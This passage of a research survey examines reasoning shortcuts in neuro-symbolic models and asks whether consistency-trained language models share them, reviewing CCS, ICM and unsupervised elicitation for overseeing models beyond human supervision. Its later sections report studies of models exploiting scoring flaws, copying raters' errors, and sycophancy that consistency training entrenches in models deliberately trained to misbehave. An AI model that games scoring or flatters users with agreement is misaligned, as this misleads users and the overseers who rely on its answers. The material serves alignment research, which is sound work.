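| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 71.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Family relations in a text | 40.0% | 79.0% (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) |
| Questions about rendered objects | 75.0% | 90.0% (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) |
| Leaf species | 81.1% | 50.9% (GPT-4o) |

If errors are independent, getting 86 percent of the five-digit sums right implies that GPT-4o read about 97 percent of single digits correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for Scallop.

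Larger models generally did better. On the digit sums, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 7.5 percent with 3 billion parameters to 79.0 percent with 72 billion. But the largest InternVL2.5 model got none of the handwritten arithmetic right, while a version half its size got 14 percent right.

The prompted models also had some concept supervision that Scallop lacked, because each prompt included two to nine worked examples, such as a digit image with its value.

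Stein and colleagues argue that trained extractors overfit to their data set. When they added slight noise to the images, accuracy on handwritten arithmetic fell by 21 points for the trained method and 6 for the prompted one. On leaves, it fell by 11 points for the trained method and 6 for the prompted one. The trained method started far enough ahead on both tasks that it would still have been more accurate than the prompted one after the drop.

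### Symbol hallucination

Stein and colleagues also examined how Scallop reached its correct answers. They use the term "symbol hallucination" for cases where a network trained through a program outputs symbols that don't appear to be in the input but lead to the right answer. (The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes this as a fault of prompted models, but in the original study it is a fault of the trained network.)

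The term covers both reasoning shortcuts and faulty programs that give the right answer only when the symbols are wrong. The leaf program, for example, uses a plant database to identify a species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. In one photograph, Gemini classified the edge as smooth and the program named the wrong species. Scallop classified it as finely serrated, which gave the right species, although the image doesn't clearly show any serration. A network could learn to do this by recognising the species and then outputting whatever properties the program needs to name it.

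Stein and colleagues examined the questions that Scallop answered correctly and the Gemini-based system answered incorrectly. Scallop had the right symbols for none of these questions about family relations, 14 percent of those about rendered objects and 16 percent of those about leaves.

These figures don't measure the overall rate of hallucination, because the cases were selected in a way that makes it more likely. If Gemini extracts the right family relations and the program still can't derive the answer, a system must use different symbols to get the right answer from that program.

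The leaf figure relies on human judgments because the data set has no labels for the three properties. Ten people each answered 45 questions about whether Scallop's description of a leaf was correct. They rejected it 59 percent of the time for edges, 60 percent for shapes and 47 percent for textures. Their agreement on texture was close to chance. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt Scallop's symbols, but only weak evidence that Gemini's were better.

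### Concept labels from vision-language models

A developer can avoid the cost of human annotation by using a large model once to label the training data, instead of prompting it for every new image. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared these labels with expert labels. They tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, Grounding DINO, which detects objects from a description, and LLaVA-Phi3, which answers questions about images.

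The quality of the labels depended heavily on the data set. On bird photographs, 97 percent of the concepts that Grounding DINO reported were present, and it found 90 percent of the concepts that were present. On Shapes3d, a data set of simple rendered objects, the figures were 18 and 64 percent. CLIP reached about 30 percent on both measures there. Pretraining had surely exposed all three models to colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial look of the images caused the poor labels.

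In their follow-up study *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) measured what models learn from these labels. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for the final label, then the score for the concepts, out of 100. A model that reported every concept as absent would score roughly 45 on concepts.

| Data set | All expert labels | CLIP labels | Grounding DINO labels | CLIP features, 340 labeled images |
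|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes | 99, 99 | 96, 57 | 49, 54 | 99, 91 |
| Celebrity faces | 96, 77 | 99, 58 | 98, 54 | 98, 69 |
| Skin lesions | 68, 65 | 51, 42 | 43, 42 | 67, 67 |
| Birds | 69, 86 | 67, 48 | 60, 79 | 80, 82 |

On faces, the model trained on CLIP's labels predicted the final label better than the one trained on expert labels, but its concepts were 19 points worse. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, but the errors come from CLIP. These models learn their concepts before the final layer, so the task labels never push the concepts towards a wrong meaning.

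The final layer can still predict well because concept scores carry extra information, a problem known as leakage. For example, a score for "young" might also reflect the name of a basketball team on a shirt, which helps the model predict gender. In the 2025 study, leakage on faces was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a model with LLaVA's labels and 0.41 for one with expert labels.

The last column of the table suggests that pretraining produces useful embeddings even when the model's concept names are unreliable. The method in that column ignores CLIP's own labels. It uses 340 images with expert labels to predict the concepts of other images, based on how similar their embeddings are. On the rendered shapes, this raised the concept score from 57 to 91 with labels for 0.7 percent of the training images. CLIP's embeddings apparently separated the shapes and colours well enough that a few labels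 could name them. The analysis by He and Li starts from the same situation, in which a network can group images but can't name the groups.

### Basic visual concepts in 2026 models

CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models are much better. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., 2026) tested six leading systems in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Astra scored 89.1 on object detection, compared with 78.4 for a specialist detector, and matched people at reading text.

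Systems still scored below people on skills that a concept extractor needs. On visual recognition, the best system scored 77.0 and people scored 98.9. The scores were 82.7 and 94.0 for counting, and 80.8 and 88.1 for reasoning about driving scenes. Rasheed and colleagues chose benchmarks for their difficulty, so the gaps may be smaller on ordinary images. The gap was larger on microscope and pathology images, where the best system scored 23.8 and people scored 82.0.

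Some errors occur because a model reports what is usual instead of what is in the picture. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) edited images to give familiar things an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6 percent on the normal images and 49.5 percent on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9 to 47.5 percent. In about three quarters of the errors on edited images, the model gave the usual number. Models made this mistake most often when a part was missing.

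These tests ran with the models' reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on for four open-weight models raised their average accuracy on edited images by only 3.8 points. Replacing a word like "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the bias seems to come from recognising the animal in the image.

This is closer to a spurious correlation than to a reasoning shortcut. The model has learned the concept of an ear, but its answer depends on what kind of animal it recognises. Pretraining on captions can remove the ambiguity between two names but still introduce new correlations.

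A model may also recognise a concept in isolation but fail to apply it across a scene. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, an October 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly judged whether a single cropped shape belonged to a given class in 95.9 percent of scenes. It counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5 percent of scenes, but counted the shapes of the given class correctly in only 72.0 percent. The study concludes that most counting errors don't come from missing or misreading individual shapes, but this conclusion depends on how many shapes a scene contains. With eight shapes and independent errors, a 4.1 percent error rate per shape would lead to at least one mistake in about 28 percent of scenes, enough to explain the whole drop in accuracy.

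### Rules with symbols that no image shows

Language models can also choose the symbols and write the rules. Given only the class names, they may choose symbols that aren't visible in the images. *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a data set of microscope images of blood cells. For basophils, a type of white blood cell involved in allergies, an earlier system called Symbol-LLM produced rules with the symbols "presence of allergic response" and "presence of allergic stimulus". These are medically relevant but can't be seen in a picture of a cell.

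When the system applies such a rule, a vision-language model still has to score every symbol, and the lowest score becomes the rule's score. A low score for the invisible symbol therefore disables an otherwise good rule, while a high score means the explanation cites something the image doesn't show.

Concept-RuleNet has a vision-language model list what is visible in a sample of training images, then gives this list to the language model that writes the rules. On five data sets, Sinha and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 5 percent over earlier systems and up to 50 percent fewer hallucinated symbols, so about half of these symbols remained even in the best case. The final answer combines the rules with the image model's direct prediction, so a correct answer doesn't show that the rules were sound.

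### Translating written descriptions into logic

In the October 2026 benchmark introduced earlier, Bortolotti and colleagues give language models the narrower task of writing a formula with symbols that are already defined. The models can write it in Python, for example, and get a chance to correct syntax errors. The formula then becomes a layer that assigns zero probability to outputs that violate it and rescales the probabilities of the others.

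The 18 tasks include digit arithmetic, driving, Sudoku and route planning. Bortolotti and colleagues score a formula by comparing the combinations of variable values it permits with those the correct formula permits. For example, the rule "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward" permits seven of the eight combinations of its three variables. A model might instead write that the car moves forward if and only if the light is green and the road is clear. This version is too strict, because it permits only four of the seven valid combinations. An empty formula would be too loose, because it permits all eight.

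If a formula is too strict, the predictor can never output the valid combinations that the formula excludes, however much training data it gets. If the formula is too loose, the network can still learn from the data to avoid the invalid outputs.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models on the benchmark. For three of them, they also trained predictors with the formulas the models generated from detailed descriptions in the best output format. The table shows the results on the 18 tasks.

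| Model | Exact | Too loose | Too strict | Both errors | No usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| olmo3-32b-think | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| qwen3-8b | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Across all models and formats, the average F1 score for formulas fell from 0.46 with detailed descriptions to 0.33 with less detailed ones.

Both loose formulas were for route planning. They permitted 1.75 times as many combinations as the correct formula and lowered the prediction score by 1 and 3 points. The strict formula, for a Kandinsky task, permitted 2 percent of the valid combinations and lowered the score by 11 points. Exact formulas from the other two models also lowered the score on that task, by 4 and 5 points, so the strictness probably accounts for only about half of the 11-point loss.

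Bortolotti and colleagues measured the quality of the formulas and the predictions but did not report a separate score for the concepts. They left the automatic choice of symbols, and its consequences, to future work. Good predictions with a generated formula are therefore not evidence that the concepts are correctly grounded. Even an exact formula allows every shortcut that a handwritten one would, and a loose formula can allow more. In the driving example, this happens if the formula omits the rule that red and green lights are never on together.

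## Do consistency-trained language models face the same problem?

When people can't check a language model's answers, they can still check whether the answers agree with each other. A model that labels both a theorem and its negation true must be wrong about one of them, even if a reviewer can't tell which. Consistency is therefore an attractive training signal for models that outperform their supervisors. Human labels become less reliable as tasks get harder, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) notes that models can learn to copy people's mistakes or exploit flaws in their feedback.

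For consistency-trained language models, the concepts are the truth values of statements, and the prior knowledge K is a set of consistency rules, such as "a statement and its negation can't both be true". A reasoning shortcut corresponds to a wrong assignment of truth values that obeys every rule.

Consistency rules provide less information than ordinary labels. A label that states the sum of two digits gives some information about the images, but in consistency training every example has the same label, "consistent". The closest earlier case is the DeepProbLog task with three images of digits and no numeric labels, where the network read every image as 0.

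### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It looks for truth in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it reads a text. Each yes-or-no question becomes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small classifier called a probe uses the activations to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The language model stays fixed while training adjusts the probe to minimise

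(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to both, which would give a loss of 0.25. A probe that gives one text a probability of 1 and the other 0 has a loss of 0. On ten data sets, CCS was on average 4 percent more accurate than asking the model directly.

The loss is also zero if every truth value is flipped. Exactly one of the two texts is true, so this is the double flip from two-bit XOR. Burns and colleagues used labels to resolve the ambiguity, reversing the probe if its accuracy was below 50 percent. One labeled statement is enough if the probe is otherwise perfect. If the correctly oriented probe is right 80 percent of the time, choosing the direction from one random label will be wrong one time in five.

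Richer rules can prevent a model from swapping true and false, even without labels. For example, if a question has three incompatible answers, at most one can be true. If one is true and two are false, swapping them makes two answers true, which breaks the rule.

It is harder to rule out the beliefs of a coherent but mistaken rater.

| Statement | What is true | Every value flipped | What the rater believes |
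|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | true | false | true |
| Cats are reptiles | false | true | false |
| Bats are blind | false | true | true |

All three readings can give each statement and its negation opposite values. A label for either statement about cats excludes the flip but not the rater's beliefs. A label for the statement about bats would exclude the rater's beliefs, but the person supplying it has to know that the rater is wrong. There may be no such person for the questions where supervisors most need help. Adding logical rules doesn't exclude the rater's beliefs if those beliefs obey the rules.

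### Why any feature satisfies the rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from other yes-or-no properties of the questions. For any such property h, such as whether a question has an even number of words, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives a loss of zero, because the two add up to 1 and the smaller is 0. For 100 questions, all 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers therefore have zero loss, though only one is entirely correct.

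A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any pattern of answers, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives those answers. (This result uses a slightly corrected loss that treats true and false symmetrically.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. The probes used in practice are simple functions of the activations, so they can't express every pattern. Farquhar and colleagues tested which patterns they learn, mainly using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

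In one experiment, the probes were supposed to learn whether film reviews were positive or negative, but each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, while many probes identified the extra word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included a random opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

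In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying other texts by topic but did not give her opinion on the text in question. She classified most topics correctly but got companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics well. The probes differed only in their random starting points, as did the XOR models that learned either the right digits or the flipped ones.

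A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the right answers. But a probe could minimize the unsupervised loss without finding them.

These results don't show that the probes found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that when her opinion is in the prompt, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the word in the proposed answer.

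Farquhar and colleagues still expect better consistency rules to have the same problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as coherent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues think a model probably contains many such truth-like features, whereas Burns had suggested that it would contain only a few, so people could list them and pick the right one.

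### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues use the pretrained model itself to choose among consistent labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels claims such as "this solution is correct" as true or false. It gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled claims) − number of inconsistencies

The first part, mutual predictability, measures how well the model predicts each label yᵢ for a claim xᵢ given the other labeled claims. The weight α balances it against the second part. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises labels one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. Developers can then fine-tune the model on the labels.

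One example in the study uses two pairs of opposite claims. The first pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four logically consistent labelings. Logic can't choose among them, but the concept of harmlessness that the model learned in pretraining favours the labeling in which honesty and correct code are more harmless.

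The table shows accuracy after training on each kind of label, next to the best CCS probe.

| Task | CCS | ICM labels | Human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing an author's gender | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

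People were right only about 60 percent of the time on the last task, so the method drew out an ability that human labels would not have.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another reward model scored the comparison, so the result measures agreement with that model's preferences rather than truth.

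ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. In a test where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. It also can't handle long inputs, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, because it has to fit many examples into one prompt.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues. It excludes patterns the model can't recognise, which logical rules alone would allow. However, a coherent rater's beliefs are also predictable from one another, as are labels that depend on whether a prompt ends in "Banana" or "Shed".

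### Tests from 2026

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that much simpler methods achieve most of ICM's gains. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the accuracy gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples, and making them logically consistent, closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap. Some of ICM's success may therefore come from showing the model what the task looks like.

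They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75 percent accuracy and then fell to about 46 percent, and a developer without correct labels to check against wouldn't know when to stop.

Another problem is that leaked labels may explain part of the success on TruthfulQA, as with SATNet. The consistency rule gives two answers to a question the same label exactly when both are true or both are false, so it depends on the correct labels. Once the model labels one answer with high confidence, the rule determines the labels of the others.

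*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on less convenient data. It replaced ICM with a method that reuses predictions and needs less compute. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

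Although the prompt was about whether each politician's statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about maths. A model with something like shortcut awareness would be less certain where there is no right answer.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, so that a feature like the extra word no longer stands out. Canavan and colleagues tried this on some of their data, and it didn't change their conclusions. They warn that failures may go unnoticed in practice, because people use these methods when they have no correct labels to test against.

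### Consistency can strengthen a bad habit

Some training methods reward consistent behavior without assigning truth values to statements. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven of these methods on open models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The table covers 160 to 175 runs for each kind of misbehavior.

| Misbehavior | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
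|---|---|
| Broad misconduct learned from narrow bad advice | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on a spurious correlation | 50% |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers (sycophancy) | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behavior that changes with the prompt and reinforces behavior that stays the same. Models can exploit a scoring flaw in many ways, but sycophantic replies nearly all follow one template of validation and praise.

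The sycophantic models' training data had a gap like those that cause reasoning shortcuts. Users proposed answers to greatest-common-divisor problems, the answers were always correct, and the model always confirmed them. "Confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user" both fit every example. The two rules lead to different responses only when a user is wrong, for example by claiming that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 when it is 6. Training the model to be more consistent doesn't favour the first rule over the second.

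Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models without instruction tuning, but barely changed in instruction-tuned ones. The improvements didn't require consistency. Training models on their own answers reduced the first two kinds of misbehavior about as often as the methods that generate consistent labels did, without increasing sycophancy.

### How close is the parallel?

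The parallel is closest for CCS, which has a concept extractor (the probe) and a fixed rule. It is weaker for ICM and weakest for training that only rewards consistent behavior.

| Claim | Neuro-symbolic predictors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings can get a perfect score | proved, with counts | proved for CCS |
| Trained models learn wrong readings | measured | measured when another feature is prominent |
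| Wrong readings fail when conditions change | measured | measured in models trained to misbehave |
| The wrong reading is a coherent rater's beliefs | not studied | plausible, but not shown |
| A given task has no wrong readings | provable for small tasks | no general test |

The last row reflects a difference between the two kinds of model. A language model has no fixed list of concepts, and nobody can write down all the rules that connect its statements, so there is no complete set of remappings to count. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues leave open whether foundation models (large pretrained models such as language models) have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and they expect that the theory will need to be extended before this can be settled.

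Pretraining may also make the true reading the easiest to find. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that methods like ICM work because the pretrained model already contains the supervision. They define coherence as the joint probability that the model gives to a whole set of answers. For learning from a few labels and many unlabeled questions, they compare ways of favouring answers that are simple to describe. They prove that the prior closest to the process that generated the data gives the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy, and argue that a pretrained model is the best such prior available.

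They offer a conjecture rather than a theorem for learning without any labels. The argument also depends on which answers the prior makes more probable. If the model gives a rater's full set of answers twice the probability of the true set, maximising coherence selects the rater's answers.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether pretraining itself favours truth. The study trained small models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model's score was the correct solution's share of the total probability the model assigned to it and all the possible wrong solutions. A model that only copied the frequencies in the data would score 50 percent.

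The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0 percent when the errors were random and 48.8 percent when they followed one coherent false rule, so in the second case it didn't favor the truth. With a different false rule, it scored 55.6 percent, which Krestnikov can't fully explain. These models are tiny by current standards, but the results suggest that training doesn't reliably filter out a coherent falsehood that is as common as the truth.

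In real text, the truth may be more common or better connected to other facts. Even allowing for the leak, ICM's score on TruthfulQA supports this, because a model that simply adopted popular beliefs would do badly on questions about misconceptions. But people have already identified and corrected those misconceptions, often in writing that a model could learn from. A coherent error that nobody has corrected yet is a harder case for label-free oversight.
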